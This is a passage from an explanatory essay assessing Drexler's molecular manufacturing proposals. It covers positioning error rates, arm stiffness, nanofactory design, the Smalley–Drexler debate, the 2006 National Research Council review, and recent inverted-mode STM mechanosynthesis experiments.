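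Large displacements are extremely rare because the tip's position follows a bell curve. A tip off by a whole bond length in a given direction would be 7.6σ from its resting place. Moving it that far takes 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or 29 kT, and the chance that it is at least that far out in that direction is about 2 in 10¹⁴.

That number is too optimistic, because a smaller displacement of the tip can also cause an error. Drexler wanted the arm to make a fragment react with a chosen end of a carbon–carbon double bond, and the wrong end is only about one bond length away. If the fragment joins whichever atom is nearer, a displacement of half a bond length, or 3.8σ, is enough to cause an error. The chance of straying that far is about 8 in 100,000. At this rate, an arm of 4 million atoms would contain around 300 mistakes.

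A modest increase in the arm's stiffness solves the problem, because stiffness appears in the exponent of the bell curve. The table applies the half-bond rule at room temperature and assumes one step for each of the 1.8 × 10¹¹ atoms in a cubic micrometre of diamond.

| Stiffness (N/m) | Typical jitter (nm) | Chance of an error per step | Expected errors per cubic micrometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.020 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 14 million |
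| 20 | 0.014 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 7,700 |
| 40 | 0.010 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.003 |
| 80 | 0.007 | 5 × 10⁻²⁷ | practically none |

In the popular description, Drexler put the error rate at one in a trillion (10⁻¹²). According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the calculations in his book allow a rate as low as 10⁻¹⁵ for this arm. Under the half-bond rule, that rate requires a stiffness of about 44 N/m, a tenth of the stretching stiffness of a single carbon–carbon bond (about 440 N/m).

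Whether an arm can be that stiff depends on its shape and material. Drexler's arm is 100 nm long and 30 nm across. The sideways stiffness of a solid rod held at one end is 3πEr⁴/4L³, where r is its radius, L is its length and E is the stiffness of the material, about 1.05 × 10¹² newtons per square metre for diamond. A solid diamond rod with the arm's dimensions has a sideways stiffness of 125 N/m, nearly three times what the arm needs. The arm would be less stiff than the rod because it contains many joints, shafts and gears, but that margin leaves room for some loss.

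The same formula explains why Drexler's arms are stubby and why he favours diamond-like materials. A rod half as thick would be sixteen times softer, at about 8 N/m. Ordinary hard plastic has an E of around 3 × 10⁹, so a plastic rod of the original size would have a stiffness of 0.4 N/m, and its tip would shake by 0.1 nm, which is far too much to pick out one atom from its neighbour.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* warns designers to watch the stiffness of everything in the mechanical loop between the tool tip and the workpiece, not just the arm, because the softness of springs joined end to end adds up. If an arm, a tool and a workpiece each have a stiffness of 40 N/m, their combined stiffness is only 13 N/m, and the chance of an error rises from 2 in 10¹⁴ at 40 N/m to 6 in a million.

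Quantum uncertainty hardly matters here, though people sometimes raise it as an objection to the whole idea. For an arm of 4 million carbon atoms with a stiffness of 10 N/m, the quantum uncertainty in position is about 0.0002 nm, a hundredth of the thermal jitter.

Thermal jitter does not rule out positioning molecules at room temperature, provided the parts are stiff enough. But the calculation covers only positioning errors from thermal jitter. The fragment might also fail to react, or the atoms around the site might rearrange. *Nanosystems* has separate sections on damage from heat, light and radiation.

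A tiny error rate also leaves many errors in a large object. In his popular description, Drexler promises that big products would have "just a few atoms out of place". At one error per trillion atoms, a kilogram of diamond would have about 50 trillion errors. Most objects would work perfectly well with such a small fraction of errors, but every part of the factory would need to tolerate some faults.

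### A million operations per second

A small arm can work fast because it does not have far to go. If a factory robot one metre long completes one movement per second, an arm 100 nm long whose tip moves at the same speed completes ten million. Moving parts also strain under their own inertia, but this stress depends on their density and the square of their speed, and not on their size. The small arm can therefore match the large one's speed without breaking. In Baum's article, Drexler gives the general rule: shrinking moving parts by a factor of a million multiplies both their frequency and their output per unit of mass by a million. (The rule leaves out friction and surface effects, which get worse as machines shrink.)

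The mechanical speeds proposed in *Nanosystems* are modest. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) reproduces the book's opening list of capabilities, which includes positioning to about 0.1 nm and more than a million operations per second for each device. At a million cycles per second, a tip that travels 100 nm out and 100 nm back moves at an average of 0.2 metres per second, which is slower than walking pace.

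The reaction also has to finish while the arm holds the reactants together. Atoms vibrate about 10¹² times per second, so two reactants held together for a microsecond get roughly a million chances to react. Holding them in place also raises their effective concentration. In a solution of one mole per litre, each reactant molecule has about 1.7 cubic nanometres to itself. A molecule held with a jitter of 0.02 nm in each direction is confined to about 0.00013 cubic nanometres, as if the solution were 13,000 times more concentrated.

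Some reactions are too unreliable even with a million attempts per cycle. An attempt to cross an energy barrier succeeds with a probability of roughly exp(−barrier/kT). For all million attempts in a cycle to fail less than once in a trillion cycles, the barrier must be no higher than about 10.5 kT, or 0.27 eV. Many useful reactions in ordinary chemistry have higher barriers, although an arm can lower some of them by pushing. Drexler claims megahertz operation only "for suitably chosen reactants", which excludes reactions whose barriers remain too high.

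### From roaming assemblers to a fixed factory

A single arm cannot make anything large, so Drexler needed a system. He had written about assemblers in much broader terms in *Engines of Creation*. Nearly thirty years later, he told Open Philanthropy (2015), a foundation looking into the technology, that the book used a less conservative standard of proof than *Nanosystems* and discussed a wider range of possibilities. He also said that his proposal does not include a "universal assembler" that could make any possible object.

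The later book describes a desktop nanofactory. Drexler says in Baum's article that it would use computers, conveyors and positioning devices of various sizes, with no enzymes, living cells or roaming nanobots. Each positioning arm would do one specialised job and could not copy itself. But if the arms together could make every type of part in the factory, the factory could build another factory.

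Freitas and Merkle describe how material would move through the factory. Small organic molecules enter in solution, and sorting devices select and orient them. Mills, which repeat the same operation on a stream of parts, build the molecules into blocks between a tenth of a micrometre and a micrometre across. Arms then join these into larger blocks, which larger, slower arms join in turn. After ten stages, the factory releases a product that weighs about a kilogram and measures about 20 centimetres, at a rate of roughly one per hour. The factory would also weigh about a kilogram.

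Drexler calls this convergent assembly. It needs few stages because each one multiplies the number of molecules in a piece. If each stage joins a thousand pieces into one, ten stages can combine 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, molecules. A one-tonne car made of carbon would contain only about 5 × 10²⁸ atoms.

If the arms work at the claimed speed of a million operations per second, a small mass of them could produce the claimed kilogram per hour. That output requires about 1.4 × 10²² atoms per second, so if each operation added one atom, it would take 1.4 × 10¹⁶ arms. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives each arm, with its supports, a volume of about 140,000 cubic nanometres and a mass of 100 million hydrogen atoms. Together the arms would fill 2 cubic centimetres and weigh a little over 2 grams. If they ran a hundred times more slowly, a hundred times as many would be needed, but these would still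 weigh only about 230 grams.

The move to a factory also means that even a convincing design from the book would not amount to a design for the "diamondoid bacteria" in Yudkowsky's scenario, which resemble the older, roaming assemblers. The calculations about tips and tools would apply to both. But a desktop factory gets purified molecules, power and instructions from outside, while a machine living on sunlight and air would have to provide all of these within about a micrometre.

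### Arguing from known law

In an appendix to *Nanosystems*, Drexler explained why anyone should believe calculations about a factory that could not be tested in 1992 and still can't be. He called the method theoretical applied science, or exploratory engineering. The website Nanotechnology Now describes it as a bridge between science and engineering, in which the theorist uses the best available science to make plans careful enough that cautious engineers might try them. *My Critique Of Drexler*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes Drexler's later definition of the subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law". His model is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who used the same approach to show that rockets could reach space long before anyone had built one that did.

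The method works because Drexler only has to show that one design is feasible, so he can make that design larger, slower and stiffer than necessary to allow for what he doesn't know exactly. If he is unsure of an arm's stiffness to within a factor of two, for example, he can aim for 80 N/m. Even if the true value is only 40 N/m, the error rate in the table above is still 2 in 10¹⁴.

The method also restricts Drexler to well-established science. *Theoretical Applied Science*, a discussion of the method, gives wormholes and better long-range weather forecasts as examples of what this rule excludes. The physics behind wormholes is too new, and better forecasts would need a scientific advance that nobody can predict. Diamond-like arms are allowed because they need no new physics.

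If the calculations are right, neither the laws of physics nor the available materials rule out nanofactories, since Drexler's designs use bonds and substances that chemists already know. This would set a minimum on what technology can eventually do, but not a maximum.

The result also would not show that anyone can build the factory, because people would have to make the first stiff arm without another one to build it with. The last part of *Nanosystems* discusses routes to the factory, working backwards in stages to things that chemists and biologists can make. But such a route depends on what people discover along the way, so known physical law cannot guarantee that it will succeed.

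The method also cannot predict when molecular manufacturing will arrive. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* compares nanotechnology to computers built from electrical relays. People knew about relays in the 1820s but did not build such computers until much later, because they lacked a theory of computation. The article suggests that theoretical models could do for molecular manufacturing what that theory did for computers. But Drexler's situation seems to be the reverse, since he had a theory but no parts.

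Rintamaki similarly mentions Tsiolkovsky and Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, to show that a lack of working machines does not make a theory wrong. That is true, but people remember these two because rockets and computers succeeded, so we can't infer from them how often designs that look sound turn out to work.

### Faults that do not show on paper

The most serious doubt about the method is that a theorist can check an arm, a mill and a conveyor separately and still miss an interaction between them that would make the factory fail. Engineers usually find such faults by building and testing the system.

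This doubt is stronger for a nanofactory than for most machines. The contents list of *Nanosystems* calls the arm a "bounded-continuum design", meaning that Drexler treated its parts as solid shapes with calculated properties without specifying every atom. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* accepts that a molecular manufacturing system would consist mostly of subsystems that nobody can yet build or test. If a factory's design rests on 10,000 independent assumptions, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 1 in 22,000.

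In Baum's article, Smalley asked how such a machine would detect and correct its errors. Drexler replied that these were questions of systems engineering as well as chemistry, and that engineers already knew how to answer them. He said a nanofactory would cope with errors and broken parts as factories do, with computer control, noise margins (gaps between signals wide enough that small disturbances don't matter) and redundancy.

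Redundancy works well against random faults, such as those caused by cosmic rays and thermal accidents. If three production lines do the same job and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of being out of action, all three will be out only one time in a million. At one misplaced atom in a trillion, about 84 per cent of cubic-micrometre blocks would contain no errors, so a factory that could detect bad blocks would not have to throw many away.

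Extra production lines do not protect against design faults, because every copy has them. If the arms jam whenever two of them share a conveyor, a factory with three lines will jam on all of them. Drexler can reply that somebody would notice and redesign the conveyor. That reply is enough to defend the claim that some design works, since only a flaw common to all designs would refute it. But it is a poor defence of any particular design, which would probably need many rounds of testing before it ran. Drexler told Smalley that reaching the goal would require a multistage engineering effort to develop parts that work together, which does not support the idea that a human or an AI could go straight from a calculation to a working factory.

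Drexler also told Smalley that his analysis had withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny. That is stronger evidence for the analysis if many people examined it. Public discussion had included no technical critiques before Garfinkel (1990) challenged the details in a magazine debate, according to the debate's introduction. More than thirty years later, Rintamaki still found surprisingly little technical writing on whether the idea is feasible, and thought most of it poor. He concluded that the mathematics in the book "seems to work enough to be interesting", though the machines might be slower or weaker than it suggests. He also found only a handful of relevant experiments.

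The physicist Richard Jones, whose own book *Soft Machines* argues for a nanotechnology closer to biology, is probably the critic who knows Drexler's *Nanosystems* best. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he concludes that the book contains no obvious errors that would quickly invalidate it. He adds that the proposals do not obviously break physical laws, though he sees serious difficulties in carrying them out. Drexler's allies do not claim much more. In *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, they begin by saying that a great many technical challenges stand between the theory and a demonstration that it is feasible.

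## Smalley's objections and what the exchange settled

Richard Smalley was the best-known scientist to claim that Eric Drexler's machines could never work, but he started out as an admirer. An article from Caltech repeats the writer Ed Regis's account that Smalley used to call himself "a fan of Eric" and gave Drexler's books to influential people at Rice University, where he taught.

In 1997 Smalley's objection was still fairly narrow. He told Pescovitz, in the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, that an assembler's fingers would be too fat and too sticky, but added that with a catalyst or an enzyme at the fingertip, "I think you can do it". Bishop (1997), in the mailing-list post *Re: Smalley's Objection to MNT feasibility*, quoted Smalley as writing that Drexler's robot "almost certainly will work" at scales above a nanometre. For Smalley, the whole difficulty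 lay in the cubic nanometre around the reacting atoms.

Smalley also suspected that an assembler would fill a cubic centimetre rather than a cubic micrometre, and would therefore take years to make anything. Bishop replied that size is irrelevant and what matters is how many atoms a machine places per second for each atom it contains. Both points hold up. A one-armed machine placing a million atoms per second would take about two days to process its own weight if it filled a cubic micrometre, and nearly six billion years if it filled a cubic centimetre. With a trillion arms, the larger machine would be as fast as the smaller one.

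### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

By September 2001 Smalley had hardened his position. In Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he asked how soon Drexler's robots would arrive and answered "never". Finney (2001) copied out his main arguments in a mailing-list post, *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*. The fat-fingers argument has four premises:

1. In an ordinary reaction, five to fifteen atoms move together in a space about a nanometre across.
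2. Getting only the product you want means controlling every one of those atoms.
3. Each atom needs its own finger to control it.
4. Fingers consist of atoms too, so that many of them will not fit.

Smalley was right about the fourth. Suppose the space is a sphere one nanometre across, and the workpiece blocks half of its surface. Fifteen fingers would have to share the remaining 1.6 square nanometres, leaving each a patch about 0.32 nm wide. Carbon atoms that are not bonded to each other stay about 0.34 nm apart, as the sheets in graphite do. Fifteen fingers would therefore be a tight squeeze even if each ended in a single atom.

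The mistake is in the third premise. In their reply later that year, *A Debate About Assemblers*, Drexler and seven colleagues pointed out that many reactions involve only two reactants. A surface can hold one and a single tool can hold the other. The remaining atoms don't need fingers, because their bonds to their neighbours already keep them in place.

Freitas and Merkle, who had both worked on that reply, later supported it with an experiment by Lee and Ho at Cornell University. Lee and Ho used a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), which images and moves single atoms using the current between a surface and a very close probe. As Physics Today reported, they set out to bond iron atoms to carbon monoxide molecules on a silver surface, and they needed only one probe. Freitas and Merkle also had a fallback in case single atoms proved too awkward to handle. Chemists could make parts of 10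 to 100 atoms in a flask, and the arm would only have to join them.

Smalley had also attacked a much faster machine than the one in *Nanosystems*. He imagined an assembler placing up to a billion atoms per second, a thousand times Drexler's figure. Drexler's side replied that a diamond-like machine running at that speed would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds, and took the discrepancy as a sign that Smalley had not understood the proposal.

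Smalley had some excuse for picturing fingers handling single atoms, because enthusiasts had for years described the technology as building things "atom by atom". According to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler has called that phrase a "technically inaccurate popularization".

The sticky-fingers argument is that the tool has to bond to whatever it carries, so the cargo may stay stuck to it at the right spot. Smalley wrote that release would "often be impossible", and concluded that nobody could ever build the machine. That conclusion does not follow from "often", because a factory needs only a set of reactions in which the workpiece holds the cargo more firmly than the tool does. Drexler's side accepted that some reactions would fail in this way.

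The critics' favourite counterexample to both arguments was the ribosome, which adds amino acids to a protein in a programmed order. A carrier molecule brings in each amino acid, and the growing chain detaches from its previous carrier as it bonds to the new amino acid. This shows that no law of physics stops a molecular machine from holding a building block and then releasing it.

But the ribosome only modestly supports the case for Drexler's own machines. It is soft, works in water, and inserts a wrong amino acid roughly once in every thousand to ten thousand. At the lower error rate, an arm that took 4 million steps to build would contain about 400 mistakes.

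### Whether precise chemistry needs water

In April 2003 Drexler sent his open letter to Smalley, with copies to several dozen researchers, officials and journalists. He called the impossible manipulators "Smalley fingers" and asked Smalley to support an independent scientific review. He reminded Smalley that Smalley himself had said in 2000 that scientists who call something impossible are "probably wrong". Smalley promised an answer, and Drexler wrote again in July when none had come.

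Smalley's answer appeared in *Chemical & Engineering News* on 1 December 2003. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced four letters: Drexler's from April, Smalley's reply, a second letter from Drexler and a conclusion by Smalley.

Smalley began by apologising for any misrepresentation, and was pleased that Drexler agreed about the fingers. He then asked what an assembler would use instead. Drexler had written that assemblers, "like enzymes and ribosomes", do not need fingers. Smalley took this to mean that they would use something like enzymes, and built a dilemma on it:

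1. Without fingers, precise chemistry requires something like an enzyme.
2. Enzymes work only in water.
3. Nobody can use water-based chemistry to make things that are unstable in water, and biology cannot make steel, copper, aluminium, titanium or crystals of silicon.

A wet assembler could therefore make little besides the materials of living things, and a dry one would depend on "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

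Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes, since positioning would serve the same purpose. He also pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes, partly by chemical vapour deposition, in which a solid grows from a reactive gas.

Chemists were already doing some dry chemistry. Smalley and his colleagues had won the Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, a type of carbon cage, which they made by vaporising graphite with a laser. But in 2003 chemists lacked a general way to make dry reactions happen at a chosen atom, which was really what Smalley was asking about. Drexler answered by referring him to *Nanosystems*.

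The premise about water is also false as Smalley stated it, although Drexler did not say so in his letter. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*, a reply published after the exchange, cites 1984 work by Zaks and Klibanov showing that many enzymes can function in organic solvents without water. Some act on vapours, with no liquid present. The institute, which Drexler co-founded, argued that this removed Smalley's only remaining grounds for rejecting mechanosynthesis.

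Enzymes can work in organic solvents, but that is no reason to expect that a mechanical tool could build diamond. A natural enzyme in an organic solvent still does the sort of chemistry it evolved to do, and a cell had to make it in water first.

The third premise rests on a confusion between the product and the process. Diamond is stable in water, but during construction water would react with the bare, highly reactive fragment on the tool before the tool reached the workpiece. Drexler's designs therefore have to be dry where the bonding happens. Smalley was right to press him on what that chemistry would be, but he had not shown that it could not exist.

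### Pushing molecules together

In his final letter Smalley relied on an argument that did not depend on his objections about fingers and water. He had outlined it in 1997: about twenty atoms take part in a typical reaction, and each can move in three directions, so the reaction follows a path through a sixty-dimensional space. An arm controls only a few of these dimensions (six, if it can both move and turn its tool). Smalley compared pushing two molecules together to pushing a boy and a girl together and expecting them to fall in love. The molecules will react, he wrote, but most of the time it will be the wrong reaction.

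The physicist Richard Jones, himself a sceptic about Drexler's programme, found the flaw in this argument. In *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, he asked what guides the atoms through all those dimensions in an ordinary flask. Nothing does, and reactions still happen there, so Smalley's argument would rule out conventional chemistry as well if it were correct.

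Jones explained why the atoms need no guide. Their energy depends on their arrangement, which can be pictured as a landscape. The starting molecules lie in one valley, the product lies in another, and the easiest route between them is over the lowest mountain pass. Atoms nearly always take that route because thermal motion rarely supplies enough energy for a higher one. Fixing one reactant to a surface simplifies the landscape by leaving the atoms fewer ways to move.

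This answers Smalley's argument as he put it, but part of his worry survives. Competing passes follow the same rule as competing bonds in Drexler's tool. At room temperature, a height difference of 0.1 eV between passes gives one wrong product for every fifty right ones, which would please most chemists. Drexler's error rate of one in a trillion requires a difference of about 0.7 eV. The success of ordinary chemistry is good evidence that many reactions have a difference of at least 0.1 eV, but much weaker evidence that they reach 0.7 eV.

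Positioning prevents many wrong reactions, and a commenter on Jones's post added that a stiff surface leaves fewer ways for a reaction to go wrong, because its atoms would have to break bonds to rearrange. These are good reasons to expect fewer errors, but they do not establish the error rate for any particular step.

Jones also pointed to an experiment by Hla and colleagues that he thought Smalley's argument would have ruled out. They used an STM to make biphenyl, a molecule of two linked carbon rings, from two molecules of iodobenzene. The tip prepared the reactants, brought them together and joined them. Jones cautioned that the team worked at 20 degrees above absolute zero, presumably to keep the molecules in place, and that bringing the fragments together was not enough to make them react. The tip also had to inject and withdraw electrons. Smalley was therefore right that pushing is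 not enough for this reaction, but a single tip still controlled every step.

### From "impossible" to a short list

Smalley's conclusion changed over time. In 2001 he called the finger problems "fundamental" and said that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world". By the end of 2003 he was arguing that only "a very, very short list" of reactions and products would work reliably. Foresight Institute called this a retreat from saying that mechanosynthesis was impossible to saying that it was limited. That describes his argument fairly, though he still insisted that nobody could build an assembler.

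A short list of reactions need not rule out molecular manufacturing. The ribosome makes essentially one kind of bond and uses about twenty kinds of amino acid, yet a chain only 100 units long has 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible sequences. But the list must cover every step in making something useful. For a self-replicator, that includes every step in making the machine itself, so one missing reaction could prevent it from copying itself. Neither man tried to write out such a list in the magazine, and laboratories were still testing individual steps in 2025 and 2026.

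Smalley ended by claiming that Drexler's "failure to provide a working strategy" showed that Drexler implicitly agreed the idea could not work. This is a bad inference. Freitas and Merkle compare the absence of assemblers with the absence of moon rockets in 1950, when an engineer could have believed a moon rocket was possible without being able to supply one.

Smalley reasonably wanted to know which reactions Drexler's factory would use and how anyone would get them to work, but Drexler had only described a kind of factory and argued that physical law permits it. The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, wrote that the two men "seemed to be talking past each other", which was true on this point.

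Freitas and Merkle put the burden of proof on Smalley because Drexler needed only one feasible design, while Smalley had to exclude them all. They are right that Smalley needed a much stronger argument than he gave. But his task was less hopeless than they suggest, because a single physical limit could have ruled out every design. Smalley looked for such a limit in the size and stickiness of atoms, which no designer can change, but his argument failed because it also assumed a particular way of using atoms.

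Drexler also had something to prove, because he claimed more than that molecular nanotechnology was possible. He told Smalley that a "dangerous illusion" of infeasibility was holding back American progress, and he called for a coordinated engineering effort. Anyone asked to fund that effort would want a plan for developing the technology as well as an argument that it could work.

### Public money and the 2006 review

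Federal research money was at stake. President Clinton had launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and Congress appropriated about $20.9 billion for nanotechnology research from financial year 2001 to 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015). Smalley was among the programme's leading advocates. The Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots* quotes him dismissing nanobots as "an impossible, childish fantasy" in remarks supporting the programme.

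Smalley seems to have been sincerely worried about public fear. Before a talk to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston, he read thirty of their essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half the students assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Drexler thought Smalley was worried about funding, and warned that false reassurance would cause a worse backlash later.

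Drexler's allies had an interest in the money too. The Foresight Institute complained that molecular manufacturing had received none of it directly. These financial interests help explain the bitterness of the letters, but they have no bearing on whether a carbon atom will detach from a tool.

An independent review might have brought the two sides closer. An earlier version of the 2003 law on nanotechnology research would have required a study of whether "molecular manufacturing" was technically sound. According to The New Atlantis, the study in the final version covered only "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules assemble by themselves. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, admitted that the group had approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the original study removed. The New Atlantis complained that the change gutted the study, since scientists had already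 achieved self-assembly.

In *A Matter of Size* (2006), the National Research Council committee partly restored the question by choosing to consider manufacturing systems that could build complex things with molecular precision, as well as self-assembly. It judged self-assembly feasible for materials and devices, but noted that its simple form cannot correct errors. If each part has a 1 per cent chance of attaching wrongly, an object of 1,000 parts comes out right only about 4 times in 100,000.

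The committee wrote that there appeared to be "no fundamental physical barrier to practicing lithography at atomic dimensions". This gives Drexler's position only limited support, because lithography here means drawing patterns on a surface, and the evidence was that researchers had used an electrical current to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from flat silicon. The committee also saw "a vast gulf" between such experiments and industrial production. It estimated that industry would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years if the smallest feature in mass production kept halving every five years. Eight halvings would reduce the 90 nm features of the time to 0.35 nm.

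The committee also wrote that, to make large objects, machines of Drexler's kind would need "a very low error rate, a very high speed, and near-perfect thermodynamic efficiency". It noted that there were technical arguments for eventually attaining all three, and attributed the more ambitious claims to the proponents. It gave counterexamples to Smalley's view that biological machinery has to stay in water, including the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis, which works in a boundary region with an electric field of more than 20 million volts per metre.

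Foresight Institute reported the outcome under the headline *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. The dispute needed experiments because the length of Smalley's list depends on how particular atoms behave.

### Which kind of "impossible"

Smalley presented his claim as the strongest kind of impossibility, one that follows from the nature of atoms. He was right about a machine that steers each of fifteen atoms with a separate finger. No advance in materials will help, because every material is made of atoms. But like the limit on making gold by chemistry, this limit applies to only one method.

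Smalley's broader claim, that nobody will ever build an assembler, is an expert verdict and so belongs in the fourth grade. He knew far more than most people about making molecules, so his doubts deserve weight. But every argument he gave for "never" contains a premise that is false or that he did not establish. Freitas and Merkle recall Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman in 1945 that the atomic bomb would never go off and added, "I speak as an expert in explosives," though his expertise was in explosives of another kind.

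The surviving part of Smalley's case belongs in the third grade, no known route. He was right that Drexler could not give him a working set of reactions, and the 2006 committee's "vast gulf" is the same type of judgement. The lack of a known route gives a defender some comfort while it lasts, but it does not limit what a better chemist could find.

Drexler's side was also too confident about how soon the gap would close. Freitas and Merkle noted that the first hand-operated artificial replicator, a set of blocks, was built in 1957, and the first fully automatic one followed 45 years later, in 2002. They added the same interval to the early 1970s, when biologists had put together a living amoeba from the parts of others, and suggested that the first molecular assembler or nanofactory might arrive between 2015 and 2019, but neither appeared in those years.

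## Experiments in placing and removing atoms mechanically

Only experiments could show how short Smalley's list of reliable reactions was, and few had been done by the end of 2003. Since 2025, one Canadian company has reported a handful of reactions of the kind Drexler wanted and counted how often each worked.

### The record before 2025

In 1990 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used an STM to drag single xenon atoms across nickel. Xenon hardly sticks to nickel, so they did not have to break any strong bonds. In 2003 Oyabu and colleagues broke strong bonds in silicon with an atomic force microscope, which measures the force between a tip and a surface. Without applying a voltage, they pressed the tip gently into the silicon to pull out a chosen atom, and put an atom back into a hole they had made. In 2008 Sugimoto and colleagues drew patterns at room temperature by swapping atoms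 between a tip and a surface.

The tip was the weak point in this kind of work. Its last few atoms take part in the reaction, but experimenters rarely knew exactly how those atoms were arranged, and the arrangement could change whenever the tip touched something.

Progress was slower on diamond, the material Drexler cared about most. Freitas and Merkle spent years calculating how tools might build it, and in 2008 they published a minimal set of nine kinds of tool. Neither Smalley nor Drexler had written out such a list, but the tools existed only as calculations. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led a project to test such proposals in the laboratory, but it ended without building anything on diamond. In 2023 a critic called the Freitas–Merkle programme "fairly dead".

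In fact the work had moved into a company, Nanofactory Corporation, which the chemist Damian Allis joined in 2008, according to his biography in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought the firm in 2017, and it became CBN Nano Technologies, based in Ottawa. Freitas and Merkle co-authored its main experimental papers. The first sign of progress was a preprint about molecules that stand on silicon and hold out a single carbon atom with two hydrogens attached. In Somewhereville's post *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), one of the company's researchers called this group nearly the smallest building block anyone could come up with.

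### Turning the microscope round

Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, addressed the problem of the tip's unknown atomic structure by swapping the shapes of the probe and sample. An ordinary STM moves a sharp tip over a flat sample, while an inverted-mode STM moves a flat-ended probe over sharp objects standing on the sample.

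The probe is a silicon pyramid about a fifth of a millimetre tall. Heating it to 1,200 °C for five minutes turns its point into a clean, flat terrace of crystal tens of nanometres across, which serves as the build site. The team's chemists make tall molecules in flasks, and the team scatters them on the silicon surface opposite the probe. Each molecule has three legs that bond to the surface, a rigid cage with a germanium atom at the top, and a head of two carbon atoms capped by an iodine atom. When the probe passes over a molecule, current flows between the head and the nearest part of the terrace, so each molecule produces its own picture of the terrace.

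Taking off the iodine leaves a carbon atom with a free bond, which turns the molecule from a probe into a tool. To remove a hydrogen atom from a hydrogen-coated terrace, the team goes through these steps:

1. They image a small patch of the terrace with a capped molecule and choose a hydrogen atom.
2. They raise the voltage until the iodine comes off.
3. They line up the bare carbon with the chosen atom and set the voltage to zero.
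4. They move the two surfaces 0.2 nm closer, pull back and take another image. If nothing has changed, they try again, going 0.05 nm deeper each time.
5. Once the image changes, they move to a fresh molecule and use it to check the result.

In the example that Barrera and colleagues describe in detail, the hydrogen came off at a depth of 0.35 nm. They calculated that the hydrogen has about 2 eV less energy on the carbon than on the silicon, but that a barrier of about 1.2 eV blocks the transfer while the surfaces are further apart. The experiment ran at 4.4 kelvin (K), where 1.2 eV is more than 3,000 kT, so heat would never carry the atom over the barrier. Moving the surfaces together shrinks the barrier until the atom crosses, with some help from quantum tunnelling near the end. This is a clean example of Drexler's claim that an arm could lower a reaction's barrier by pushing.

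The tool was much more reliable at removing a hydrogen atom than at removing the intended one. It removed a single atom in 27 of 28 trials, but only 20 of those atoms came from the intended spot, according to the paper's supplement. In the other trial the tool seems to have broken, and the next approach went too deep and stripped hydrogen from a large area. When the team then tried to remove a second atom to complete a pair, it succeeded in all 24 trials and hit the target in 21.

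Thermal jitter, the main source of error in Drexler's calculation, probably did not cause the misses. At 4.4 K, an arm with a stiffness of 10 N/m would shake by about 0.0025 nm, less than a hundredth of the distance to the next hydrogen atom. More likely causes are drift in the mechanism that moves the probe and bending of the tool. The free bond left behind can also hop to the neighbouring silicon atom after the reaction, and the team could sometimes make it hop back. A nanofactory would use different mechanisms, but it would also have sources of error that a jitter formula leaves out.

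### Putting carbon down

Adding atoms is closer to what an assembler would have to do. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) placed two carbon atoms from the same molecule on the terrace, as described in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*.

The researchers first used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms from opposite sides of a trough between rows of silicon atoms. With the voltage at zero, they pressed an uncapped tool towards the gap until the tool's end carbon bonded to one of the exposed silicon atoms. When they pulled the tool away, the bond between the carbon pair and the germanium broke. The pair stayed on the surface, and its free end bent over and bonded on the other side of the trough.

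This worked in 184 of 197 attempts. By repeating it with fresh tools, the team drew an X from nine pairs of carbon atoms. They also pressed a second pair onto one already in place, forming a carbon–carbon bond and a four-atom chain that nobody had reported before. Their longest counted sequence took four steps and produced two such chains side by side. In the cold microscope, the pairs stayed unchanged for days to weeks and the chains for days.

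Across the four steps, 24 of 351 attempts failed. In nine of them the tool took a hydrogen atom from a neighbouring site, and another 11 gave odd results that never recurred. The last step had the lowest success rate, 27 of 32. Cowie and colleagues suggest that the new pair sometimes bonded to the finished chain beside it, directly or after leaving the tool. This could become a bigger problem in larger structures, because each carbon atom added gives the next one more to react with.

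Someone designing the tool from bond strengths alone would have expected it to fail. Cowie and colleagues give 5.200 eV for the germanium–carbon bond and 5.139 eV for the silicon–carbon bond. If the weaker bond broke first, the pair would leave with the tool, but in the experiments it nearly always stayed on the silicon. The team's simulation of the whole pull agrees with this result. The calculated gap between the bond energies is only 0.06 eV, and those energies come from simplified models.

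The cold also makes it much easier to break the right bond. Drexler's tool needs a difference of 0.7 eV between competing bonds at room temperature, but only 0.01 eV at 4 K. These success rates are therefore weak evidence of how the same reaction would perform in a warm factory.

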